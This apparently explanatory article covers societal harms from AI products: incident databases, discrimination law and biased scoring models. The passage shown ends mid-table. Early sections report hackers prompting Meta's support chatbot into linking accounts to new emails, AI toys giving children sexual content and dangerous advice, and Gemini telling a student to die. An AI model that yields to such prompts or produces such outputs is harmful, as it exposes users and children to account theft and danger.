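# Societal harms from AI products: discrimination, ethical misalignment and unintended misuse

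## What an AI product is and how its harms are recorded

Products built on artificial intelligence can harm people even when their makers intend no harm. A product may treat one group of people worse than another (discrimination). It may work as designed but serve an aim that conflicts with the interests of the people it affects (ethical misalignment). People may also use it in ways its designers did not intend, maliciously or not (misuse). Public databases now record thousands of cases, involving chatbots, search engines, face recognition, driver assistance and many other products.

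In one of them, from April 2026, hackers took over Instagram accounts through an AI support chatbot that Meta, Instagram's owner, had deployed to help people recover their accounts. According to *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), the attackers used simple text prompts to get the chatbot to link existing accounts to new email addresses, which let them bypass the identity checks. Ordinary users, the retailer Sephora and the holders of the former Obama White House account lost control of their accounts. Pro-Iranian messages appeared on some accounts, and others were put up for sale.

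### The product and the model inside it

A model is a program that has learned from data to produce text, images, scores or decisions. An AI product combines a model with the interface, instructions, data, settings and safeguards through which people use it, or through which an organisation uses it to judge them. People lost accounts through Meta's assistant because Meta had connected the model's text to a system that could change an account's email address. Nobody would have lost an account if the model had produced the same text without that connection.

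Kumma is a $99 talking teddy bear that the Singapore company FoloToy built on GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI. In November 2025 the Public Interest Research Group (PIRG), an American consumer watchdog, published tests in which the bear discussed spanking and other sexual practices and explained how to find knives, according to Fox Business' *Watchdog group warns AI teddy bear discusses sexually explicit content, dangerous activities*. Even with the same model, a small child talking to a teddy bear is in a different position from an adult who asks a chatbot about such things and may simply get the answer they wanted.

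The safeguards a product needs also depend on who uses it. Education Week reported in *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (2026) that a tester from the nonprofit Common Sense Media posed as a child and asked another toy, Miko 3, for a good place to jump from. The toy suggested a roof or a window and added a warning to be safe. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media judged the safeguards on such toys better than those on chatbots designed for adults, but still insufficient.

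Makers of models often know little about the products that other companies build on them. OpenAI cut off FoloToy's access after the PIRG report, IBTimes UK reported in *OpenAI Steps In After FoloToy's AI Teddy Bear Talks Inappropriate Sexual Topics*. But when PIRG's staff later signed up as developers with OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, none of the four asked a substantive question about their plans. The companies required only basic details such as an email address and a credit card. Only Anthropic asked about the intended use and whether the product was for minors. The testers then built a simulated AI teddy bear on three of the platforms, in under 15 minutes each, according to Futurism's *Model Behavior*.

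### Providers, deployers, users and affected persons

Almost every case involves four roles. The provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and supplies it under its own name. The deployer is an organisation that uses the system in its own work. A user operates the product directly, and an affected person is anyone its output has consequences for, whether or not they use it. When an employer buys software to screen job applications, the vendor is the provider, the employer is the deployer, its recruiters are the users, and the applicants are affected persons who may never see the product.

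One organisation can hold several roles, as Meta did when it both provided and deployed its support assistant. Roles can also be divided between organisations. With Kumma, FoloToy was the provider and OpenAI supplied a component. The people harmed by a product may be its users or others, as two incidents from November 2024 involving Google's parent company, Alphabet, show. In one, a student asked the Gemini chatbot for homework help and it told the student to die, so the user was the person harmed. In the other, changes to Google's search algorithms cut the traffic of independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80 per cent. The outlets were affected because they depended on what Google's search engine showed its users.

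Sources can disagree about who holds which role. Editors of the AI Incident Database, a public archive of AI harms, list the Instagram hackers as deployers alongside Meta. Allmendinger and colleagues count only Meta as a deployer because they follow the European Union's AI Act, which excludes people who use an AI system privately. On that reading, the hackers were users and the account holders were affected persons.

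### Risk, hazard, incident and harm

The most widely used definitions come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body. In *Name it to tame it*, the OECD treats risk as a function of an event's probability and the severity of its consequences. An AI incident is an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to actual harm. The harm may be to people's health, critical infrastructure, human or other legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm but has not yet done so.

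Other bodies define incidents differently. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions in use and reports that the AI Incident Database accepts "near harm" as well as alleged harm, while the EU AI Act's category of "serious incident" requires harm that has happened. The talking toys are a borderline case. The OECD's monitor has an entry, *AI Toys Expose Children to Harmful Content and Privacy Risks* (2025), whose machine-written explanation attributes direct harm to the toys, but the conversations PIRG published were those of its own testers. Under the OECD's definitions, such a test by itself is evidence of a hazard, and it becomes part of an incident only if real children had similar conversations and were harmed.

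*Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 172 articles and frameworks, mostly from computing research, and sorted the harms it found into five kinds.

| Kind of harm | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Allocative | People in some groups unfairly lose jobs, housing, credit, care or other goods and opportunities | A system that matches candidates to employers ranks men's CVs above those of other applicants |
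| Representational | Outputs stereotype, demean or leave out a group | An image search for "unprofessional hairstyles" disproportionately returns pictures of Black women |
| Quality of service | The product works less well for some groups | Speech recognition has a word error rate of 35 per cent for Black speakers and 19 per cent for white speakers |
| Interpersonal | The product damages relations between people, or someone's control over their life, health or privacy | After a break-up, a woman's air conditioning cuts out as she drives, and she learns that a second person has connected to her car through its app |
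| Social system | Damage builds up in public knowledge, culture, politics, the economy or the environment | Automated accounts create the false impression that large numbers of people agree |

The kinds of harm overlap, and Shelby and colleagues coded more than one kind in about 80 per cent of the articles. Speech recognition that transcribes some accents inaccurately causes a quality-of-service harm to a person dictating a message. If an employer uses the same software to assess video applications, that person can miss out on a job, which is an allocative harm.

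A second scheme, from Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues at the AI developer Google DeepMind, sorts harms by where one has to look to find them. Their 2023 paper, *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, distinguishes three layers, which it illustrates with misinformation. At the capability layer, testers measure how often a system produces false statements. At the human interaction layer, they study whether people believe those statements, which depends on who the readers are, what they use the system for and whether the product labels its output clearly. At the systemic layer, the concern is the effect on public knowledge and on trust in shared media, which depends partly on whether a society has institutions that check facts and publish reliable information. A model that invents facts at a fixed rate may therefore mislead many people in a search engine but nobody in a fiction-writing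 tool. Weidinger and colleagues consider capability tests necessary but insufficient, because context determines whether a capability causes harm.

A single case can involve discrimination, ethical misalignment and misuse. The review includes housing advertisements targeted by race among its allocative harms. People excluded by the targeting see fewer homes to buy or rent, which is discrimination whatever a court would make of the advertiser's intent. The advertising system works correctly when it delivers each advertisement to the audience the advertiser selected, but this serves the advertiser at the expense of people looking for a home, which is ethical misalignment. If the provider offered its targeting tools to help sellers find interested customers, an advertiser who uses them to exclude a racial group has also misused the product.

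### How the databases collect cases

Three public collections supply most of the evidence on how often such incidents happen. The AI Incident Database, run by the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative, began with a list of links from two earlier collectors. According to the database's *Initial Collection Methodology*, a research assistant searched Google for key words from those links and read the promising results on the first three pages. Anyone can now submit a report, and editors accept or reject it under a set of rules that grows as new kinds of cases arrive. Each record includes a date, a description, the alleged deployer, the people harmed or nearly harmed, and the system involved. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) cites 5,499 reports on 1,366 distinct incidents as of March 2026.

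The AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) Repository started in June 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks of AI. According to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, it has since become an open, public-interest resource. It covers controversies as well as incidents.

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor is largely automatic. A news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day groups them into events and passes on those that mention AI. A small language model filters out events that look unrelated to incidents or hazards, and a larger one checks the rest. The models then classify each article in the same way, and the majority label determines whether the event counts as an incident, a hazard or neither. Another model writes the title, summary and other details from three of the articles and merges reports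 that seem to describe the same event. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the monitor keeps between 10 and 30 of about 1,000 events a day. The OECD does not verify the news reports, and it expects them to cover only some of the incidents and hazards that occur.

Allmendinger and colleagues merged all three collections to compare the incidents with companies' filings to investors. They screened the OECD entries for actual harm, combined duplicates, and counted a continuing episode and any later lawsuits as one incident. This left 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and early September 2026, 6,129 from the OECD monitor and 2,872 from the other two databases. A language model assigned each incident to a type of risk. On a sample of 100, its labels agreed closely with those of a human coder (a Cohen's kappa of 0.92, where 1 is perfect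 agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

The category of malicious actors and misuse accounts for 3,828 of the incidents, or 43 per cent. For 1,706 of these, the researchers could not identify a provider or deployer, perhaps because a journalist who reports on a faked video often cannot tell which program made it. The category covers disinformation, surveillance, cyberattacks, weapons, fraud and scams, so it leaves out much of the misuse that involves no malice. It also omits some malicious misuse, such as the Instagram takeovers, which hackers carried out by abusing a product but which this scheme counts as a security vulnerability. The 43 per cent is therefore only a rough guide to how often the records describe malicious use of AI, and it is a poor measure of misuse in the wider sense.

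The total also depends on how researchers select and merge the records. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) used 9,705 entries from the same three sources.

### Why the counts are not rates

Rates of harm from AI products are hard to calculate because people outside the companies usually don't know how many conversations, rankings or decisions take place, and most harms don't have to be reported publicly. In aviation, by contrast, US law requires the industry to report accidents and incidents, and deaths can be measured against the distance passengers travel. Air travel fatalities per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970, according to the AI Incident Database's *Defining an “AI Incident”*.

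Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that a raw count mixes three quantities. In the simplest case they multiply:

recorded incidents = number of uses × harms per use × share of harms that someone records

Recorded incidents can rise whether products are getting worse, staying the same or getting better. Suppose use of a product doubles in a year, each use becomes half as likely to cause harm, and journalists become twice as likely to report the harm that occurs. Recorded incidents would double, even though the product had become safer to use.

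The number of harms a single record represents also varies enormously. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm among American users. They found two matching records for 2024, each describing one person's suicide. For 2025 they found twelve, which they estimated to represent between 10,014 and 110,025 harms. Six of the twelve concerned individuals, three reported safety tests, and three were composite accounts, one of them based on a statement by OpenAI about its users. The number of records rose sixfold and the estimated number of harms at least five thousandfold, though much of the second increase may reflect what OpenAI chose to disclose.

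News coverage shapes the collections in other ways. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* groups the monitor's stories into 14 themes and finds that some take a growing share of coverage, some come and go, and others decline. Large firms from English-speaking countries are overrepresented because more journalists watch them, and they also have more users to harm. Dramatic events are more likely to make the news than slow ones. An applicant whom a ranking system puts at the bottom of a list typically gets a rejection without an explanation, so journalists have no story to report. Companies' own monitoring catches only some of the harms that the news misses. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3 per cent of the incidents, and they warn that harms spread thinly over many people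 may be detected only if those people complain.

If their records are accurate, the databases give a lower bound on the harm that has occurred, which is how Mengesha and colleagues use them. But the records include allegations that no court or investigator has tested, so even this lower bound could be too high.

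## Discrimination with and without intent

An employer that refuses to hire women commits what US law calls disparate treatment. If it instead uses a rule that doesn't mention sex but that far fewer women than men can meet, and it can't justify the rule, US law calls this disparate impact. European law draws a similar line between direct and indirect discrimination. Unintended discrimination matters especially for AI products, because a model can learn a pattern that nobody at the company chose. Since April 2025 the US government has been trying to end liability for disparate impact.

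### The definitions

Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected trait such as race or sex. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits US employers from discriminating against any individual "because of" race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The employer's motive matters, but it need not be hostile. An employer who turns Black applicants away only because customers prefer white staff still discriminates intentionally, according to *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) by the Office of Legal Counsel, the Justice Department office that advises the executive branch on the law.

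Disparate impact occurs when a neutral rule burdens one group more than another without sufficient justification. The Supreme Court interpreted Title VII to prohibit this in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power required a high-school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Both requirements fell more heavily on Black applicants and employees, and neither was significantly related to job performance. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company because it concluded that Congress was concerned with the consequences of employment practices as well as the motives behind them. In 1991, Congress added the doctrine to the statute and limited compensatory and punitive damages under Title VII to intentional discrimination.

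The European Union's Racial Equality Directive of 2000 defines direct discrimination as treating one person less favourably than another in a comparable situation on grounds of racial or ethnic origin. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice would put people of one origin at a particular disadvantage. Such a measure is lawful if it has a legitimate aim and the means are appropriate and necessary. Other directives use the same definitions for sex, religion, disability, age and sexual orientation. Direct discrimination does not require a discriminatory motive, whereas disparate treatment in American law usually does.

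### Statistical differences and errors

A difference between groups is not by itself discrimination. *DOJ Issues Opinion Stating EEOC Disparate Impact Guidelines Are Unconstitutional* (2026), by the law firm Parsons Behle & Latimer, gives the example of a requirement to lift 100 pounds. More women than men may fail it, and the requirement is lawful only if business necessity justifies it. A removals company whose staff carry pianos might be able to justify it, but a call centre could not, even if the gap between men and women were the same at both.

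Inaccuracy is a different fault from discrimination. A screening program that loses one application in ten at random is a bad product, but it doesn't put any group at a disadvantage. A program can also be accurate and discriminatory. Suppose a company trains one to predict which employees its managers will promote, and the managers favour men. The better the program predicts their choices, the more closely it reproduces their preference. Errors may be discriminatory when they fall more heavily on one group, such as when speech recognition gets almost twice as many words wrong for Black speakers as for white speakers.

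### The three steps of a US claim

Suppose a retailer screens applicants with a program that lowers the score of anyone with a gap in their employment record. Women pass less often than men because they more often leave work to care for children. If a rejected applicant sues under Title VII, the case goes through three steps, which the Office of Legal Counsel draws from the statute.

She must first show that a particular practice causes the disparity. Showing that the workforce has few women is not enough. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery showed that most cannery workers were nonwhite and most other employees were white. The Supreme Court held that these totals did not identify a practice that had caused the difference. Identifying a practice can be hard with software, because a single score may combine hundreds of inputs. Under the 1991 Act,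 if the applicant can show that the elements of a decision process cannot be separated for analysis, the court may treat the whole process as one practice.

The employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". Title VII defines neither phrase. The retailer might produce data showing that people with long gaps in their records sell less or leave sooner. In *Wards Cove*, the Court left the burden of persuasion on the workers even at this stage, but Congress moved it to employers in 1991.

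If the retailer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that the retailer refuses to adopt an alternative that would serve it equally well with less disparity. For example, the program might ignore gaps of less than two years. A software provider can easily test such alternatives by running old applications through several versions of a model and comparing the results. An applicant would have to obtain the model and the data through the court.

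### The four-fifths rule

Employers have long used a simple calculation to judge whether a disparity is large enough to need justification. It comes from section 4D of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), which four federal agencies adopted together. One of them was the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII. Under the rule, the agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. If an employer selects 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women, the calculation is:

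selection rate for men = 50 ÷ 100 = 0.50

selection rate for women = 35 ÷ 100 = 0.35

ratio = 0.35 ÷ 0.50 = 0.70

The ratio is below 0.80, so the result counts as evidence of adverse impact. The employer would have had to select 40 women to reach the threshold. The calculation cannot show why the gap arose, whether anyone intended it or whether the job justifies it. It also does not reflect how many people applied. The table compares the rule with a two-proportion z-test, a standard statistical test that estimates how often chance alone would produce a gap this large if men and women had equal prospects.

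| Men selected | Women selected | Ratio | Below 0.80? | Probability of a gap this large by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 of 100 | 35 of 100 | 0.70 | Yes | About 3 per cent |
| 10 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 0.70 | Yes | About 34 per cent |
| 10 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 0.80 | No | About 53 per cent |
| 5,000 of 10,000 | 4,100 of 10,000 | 0.82 | No | Practically zero |
| 98 of 100 | 90 of 100 | 0.92 | No | About 2 per cent |

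With 20 applicants of each sex, selecting one more woman takes the employer from failing the four-fifths rule to passing it. The rule is even less reliable for smaller groups. If a fair process gave each of ten men and ten women a 50 per cent chance of selection, one sex's selection rate would fall below four-fifths of the other's 56 per cent of the time. With 100 of each, this would still happen between 11 and 12 per cent of the time.

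In large samples the rule can miss real disparities. An employer that selects 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,100 of 10,000 women passes, although a gap of 900 is very unlikely to be due to chance. The rule can also miss disparities when nearly everyone is selected. In the last row of the table, women are five times as likely as men to be rejected, yet the ratio of selection rates is close to 1. The Guidelines allow for some of these problems. Smaller differences can count as adverse impact if they are both statistically and practically significant, and larger ones may not count if the numbers are small and the difference is not statistically significant. A product that reports only "passes four-fifths" leaves out these qualifications.

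The ratio also depends on whom the employer counts. Women who don't apply because a job advertisement put them off are left out of the calculation. A company can pass overall while one of its departments fails, or the reverse. Equal selection rates are only one of several statistical criteria of fairness, and these criteria can conflict.

### Can an unintended disparity be wrong?

The case for holding employers responsible for unintended disparities rests on four premises:

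1. Losing a job opportunity harms a person whether or not anybody intended it.
2. An employer who chooses a screening method can find out whom it excludes and whether it predicts anything the job requires.
3. If the method predicts nothing the job requires, or another would work as well with less disparity, the employer has no sufficient reason to impose the harm.
4. It is wrong to impose a serious and avoidable harm without sufficient reason, and worse when the harm falls on people whom earlier discrimination has already held back.

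An employer can therefore wrong people through a disparity it never intended. Charlotte Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, applies similar reasoning to AI in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*. She argues that the legal test for any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires, and warns that automated systems can reject qualified people for reasons even the employer cannot explain.

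The fourth premise is the most open to dispute. A pointless test harms every qualified person it rejects, men as well as women, so it is unclear why the law should intervene only when the rejections are unequal. One answer is that bad luck with one employer's arbitrary test tends to be offset by better luck with another's, whereas obstacles linked to race or sex tend to hold back the same people repeatedly. This answer is weaker when many employers buy the same screening product, because an arbitrary rule unrelated to race or sex can then also reject the same person repeatedly.

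The Office of Legal Counsel gives disparities a smaller role, as evidence of hidden intent, and considers liability proper only where the circumstances strongly suggest intentional discrimination. It points out that even in *Griggs* there were grounds for suspicion, because Duke Power had segregated its jobs by race and introduced its new test requirement on the day Title VII took effect. But this approach offers little to an applicant whom a model rejects because of a pattern it learned from old data. There may be no hidden motive for a court to uncover, even though, if the first three premises are true, the applicant has lost a job for no good reason.

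The Office's main objection is that holding employers liable for effects pushes them to decide by race. Nearly every job requirement excludes more people from one group than from another, so nearly every employer could be sued. Defending a requirement is expensive, since validating a test under the Uniform Guidelines means meeting between 19 and 34 "essential" documentation requirements, depending on the method. It may be cheaper to adjust hiring until the numbers look balanced, but that is intentional discrimination against the people passed over. The Office argues that because the government may not discriminate by race, it may not pressure employers to do so either.

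*Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) is the Office of Legal Counsel's leading example. The city of New Haven, Connecticut, discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done better than others. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, since the city lacked a strong basis in evidence to believe it would lose a disparate-impact case. The city had acted on race although it probably faced no liability, and the Office takes this as proof of how strong the pressure is.

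Law professors Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson have replied in an essay whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026). They argue that the statute does not require racial proportionality and that the Office has no evidence for its claim that the doctrine forces employers to discriminate. An employer can defend a requirement as necessary, or replace it with a better one for everybody. Title VII also states that employers do not have to give preferential treatment to correct a statistical imbalance.

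The Office can answer that an employer with a good defence still has to pay legal bills. But validation has benefits as well as costs. The Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, many of whose members design selection tests, argues in a policy brief, SIOP (2025), that well-designed and validated procedures can raise productivity by 20 to 50 per cent. If so, many employers have a commercial reason to validate their tests, although they could do so without federal guidelines.

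Much of this dispute depends on how often employers respond to the threat of a suit by adjusting numbers by race, and how often they respond by checking or improving their tests. Neither side has established this. *Ricci* is an example of the first response, but one case cannot show how common it is. New Haven also lost, which gives later employers a reason not to copy the city.

### Where US law stands

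In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aims to eliminate the use of disparate-impact liability as far as possible, according to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* reports that the EEOC has since stopped investigations based on disparate impact. Kalpana Kotagal, the only commissioner appointed by a Democrat, objected to the agency's new enforcement plan and pointed to the biases AI hiring tools can contain.

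On 9 June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel advised the EEOC that its guidelines on disparate impact were unconstitutional. Its opinion would make all three steps of a claim harder for the person suing:

- The applicant must prove that the practice itself, and not some outside factor, caused the disparity.
- The employer need show only that the practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. Background checks, aptitude tests and SAT scores count as job-related unless someone shows otherwise.
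- The applicant must prove that an alternative would be equally effective, taking its cost into account.

On this reading, the retailer in the earlier example would probably not need data about employment gaps. A plausible reason for preferring people with continuous work histories might be enough. The opinion does not address disparate-impact claims about age, which arise under a different statute.

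Other agencies acted first on the Uniform Guidelines. The Office of Personnel Management, which sets rules for federal hiring, removed references to them from its regulations effective 31 July, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*. The Department of Labor removed its own copy, along with its affirmative-action rules for federal contractors, effective 26 October, HR Daily Advisor reports. The EEOC sent its withdrawal of the Guidelines to the White House for review in October, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The government's regulatory agenda had projected a final rule in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, the law firm Ogletree Deakins notes. The EEOC appears not to have issued a final rule by early December.

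Meanwhile, on 28 October, the EEOC voted 2–1 to rescind its guidance cautioning employers against using arrest and conviction records, according to Colvin (2026), in *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*. On 8 December it voted 2–1 to stop requiring large companies to report their workers' race, ethnicity and sex each year. Andrea Lucas, who chairs the agency, argues that the reports encourage employers to discriminate and that investigators can still subpoena data. Kotagal replied that ending them would make discrimination harder to prove, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026). The reports helped investigators decide which employers to look at, but they covered only existing workers, and an investigator needs records of who applied to calculate a screening program's selection rates.

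These are all changes in federal enforcement policy. The executive order did not change the statute, which only Congress can amend, though the Supreme Court could reinterpret it or strike it down. Courts do not have to follow the Office of Legal Counsel, and applicants can still bring private suits. They did so over hiring software in *Mobley v. Workday*, which also raises the question of who is responsible for a product's harms. State law can also create liability. Ogletree Deakins reports that a growing number of jurisdictions require bias audits of automated hiring tools and apply their own disparate-impact standards.

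If the Guidelines were withdrawn, employers would therefore still need to defend their tests but would lose an accepted method of doing so. The firm advises employers to keep their validation records, because courts may still find the Guidelines' principles persuasive.

### Two hard cases

A model can discriminate by race without receiving anyone's race. For example, it might receive applicants' postcodes, which may be a good proxy for race in a segregated city. If a manager chose postcodes to keep Black applicants out, this is disparate treatment, because adopting a neutral rule for a racial purpose is still intentional discrimination. If nobody had that purpose and the model merely learned that past recruits came from certain districts, one could argue that race still made the difference, since the same applicant would probably have lived elsewhere, and scored higher, if white. That argument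 is difficult to make in US courts, which usually look for a discriminatory purpose.

Even knowing about the disparity may not establish intent. In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), a constitutional case about a hiring preference for veterans, the Supreme Court distinguished between choosing a policy because it harms a group and choosing it despite that harm. An employer who reads an audit of the postcode model and keeps using it may therefore lack intent in the legal sense.

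Disparate impact fits the case better, but the result depends on how the court interprets "business necessity". If the employer must show that postcodes predict performance, it may well lose. If it needs only a rational purpose, it could argue that people who live nearby are more likely to arrive on time.

The European concepts can cover some proxies without evidence of motive. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), a British council let people of state pension age, then 60 for women and 65 for men, swim free. A 61-year-old man had to pay while his wife, also 61, did not. The House of Lords held that this was direct sex discrimination, even though the council had only wanted to help pensioners. For people of 61, pension status depended entirely on sex. Postcodes are a much looser proxy for race, so a claim about the hiring model would normally be for indirect discrimination, which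 the employer could try to justify.

The opposite problem arises when a model uses race to equalise outcomes. Suppose an employer has 85 places, and its test would select 50 of 100 white applicants and 35 of 100 Black applicants. The software provider sets a lower pass mark for Black applicants than for white applicants, and 42 white and 43 Black applicants pass. The disparity almost disappears, but eight white applicants lose their places because of their race. That is disparate treatment, and the 1991 Act forbids employers from using different cut-off scores by race in employment tests.

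Some voluntary programmes have qualified for a narrow exception. In *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979) the Supreme Court upheld a plan that reserved half the openings in a training programme for Black employees. The plan was temporary, addressed severe underrepresentation and did not require the company to dismiss any white workers. *Weber* remains in force, according to Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026), although the Office of Legal Counsel suggests that later decisions may have undermined it.

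A provider can also use race only during development. It might measure selection rates by race, compare several equally accurate models and pick the one with the smallest disparity. The finished product would apply one rule to everyone and never receive an applicant's race. This is close to what the third step of a disparate-impact claim requires of an employer. Yet the Office of Legal Counsel also holds that even a neutral measure is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to change the racial balance. An employer therefore risks a disparate-impact suit for refusing the less discriminatory model and an intentional-discrimination suit for choosing it because it reduces the disparity.

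The majority in *Ricci* offered a partial solution by accepting that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. A company that compares models before launch can rely on that passage. Its position would be much weaker if it threw out the results after applicants had their scores, as New Haven did.

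## How a product comes to treat groups unequally

To build a product that scores or ranks people, a team decides what to predict, collects past examples, trains a model on them, sets a cutoff and deploys the product. The product's decisions may then become examples for training the next version. Inequality between groups can enter at any of these steps, and a remedy for one cause often does nothing about another. Developers can, for instance, give an underrepresented group's examples more weight in training. Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2026), in *ECHO*, accept that such corrections can reduce some biases but argue that they cannot guarantee a harmless product.

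### Choosing what to predict

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use software to find the patients who need them most. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one of the most widely used of these products. Unlike most outside researchers, they had access to the algorithm's inputs, its scores, the quantity it predicted and data on the patients' later health.

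The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients of a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The software gave each patient a risk score. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th. If the score measured need equally well for both groups, Black and white patients with the same score would be about equally ill. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same scores.

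The algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the following year, without using race. Its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. Among patients with the top 5 per cent of scores, care cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so accurate cost predictions understated how ill Black patients were. Because all the patients had insurance, the researchers considered other explanations for the gap, such as difficulty getting transport or time off work, lower trust in doctors, and discrimination.

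To estimate the effect on places, the researchers ran a simulation that replaced white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the Black and white patients at the cutoff were equally ill. The Black share of those automatically identified rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The simulation used patients' actual health, which a working product would have to predict, so a real product might not raise the share as much. The researchers therefore also trained three new models in the same way, changing only what each one predicted. The table describes the 3 per cent of patients whom each model ranked highest.

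| What the model predicted | Black share of the group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of selected patients who were Black. The patients selected this way also accounted for less of the spending, which matters to a hospital that wants the programme to save money. Cost was therefore a defensible target, and it was the industry's usual one. The number of chronic conditions is also an imperfect target, because the sickest patients are not necessarily those who would benefit most from extra help.

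More data would not have solved the problem. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients and found the same bias. Training on more patients would only have made the forecasts of spending more precise. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* says that collecting more data can help when the data are at fault, but that a wrong assumption built into the program calls for an audit.

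Review by doctors made little difference. Black patients were 19.2 per cent of those who enrolled, compared with the 18.3 per cent expected if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores. The researchers and the manufacturer got much better results when they tried a new target, an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost. The number of excess chronic conditions among Black patients, compared with white patients with the same scores, fell by 84 per cent.

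When the paper appeared, the two sides were still working to include such changes in a future version. Within days, New York's financial and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum sold the algorithm. The regulators told the company to show that the algorithm did not discriminate or to stop using it.

### Learning from past decisions

A company that wants software to pick good employees has no direct measure of who would be good, but it has records of past applicants and of the people it hired. Amazon began building recruiting software from such records in 2014, according to *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), for which Dastin interviewed five people familiar with the project. A team in Edinburgh built 500 models for particular jobs and locations and trained them to recognise about 50,000 terms from past candidates'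 CVs. The tool rated applicants from one to five stars.

By 2015 Amazon had found that its hiring tool did not rate candidates for technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. The tool had learned from ten years of CVs, mostly from men. It marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. It favoured verbs more common on male engineers' CVs, such as "executed" and "captured". Goodman argues in *Why Amazon’s Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women* that software that looks for CVs resembling those in its training data is virtually certain to reproduce the make-up of the existing workforce.

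Amazon changed the programs to treat the known terms neutrally, but the models might still have sorted candidates by other signs of sex. The company disbanded the team by early 2017. The tool also often recommended unqualified people, and its results were close to random, so the case is not evidence that Amazon gave up an otherwise accurate product for fairness.

It is also unclear whether anyone missed out on a job because of the tool. Dastin's sources said recruiters looked at its recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, though it did not dispute that they had seen the recommendations. By 2018 the company was using a much reduced version for chores such as removing duplicate profiles, and a new team in Edinburgh was trying again, this time with a focus on diversity.

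Another ten years of similar CVs would have taught the models the same preferences. A better remedy is to train on a more direct measure of the ability to do the job, such as marks on work samples from assessors who don't know who produced them. Managers' performance ratings are easier to obtain, but Obermeyer and colleagues note that race and gender biases affect these too. An employer also has no ratings for the people it rejected.

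### Why deleting the protected trait is not enough

Suppose that 100 men and 100 women, all equally qualified, applied to a company, and its managers hired 50 of the men and 30 of the women. The company now trains a model on those decisions. It removes the applicants' sex from the data, leaving only the hiring decisions and whether each CV mentions playing football. Football has no bearing on the job and did not influence the managers, but 80 of the men mention it and only 20 of the women do.

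| CV mentions football | Men | Women | Men hired | Women hired | Share hired |
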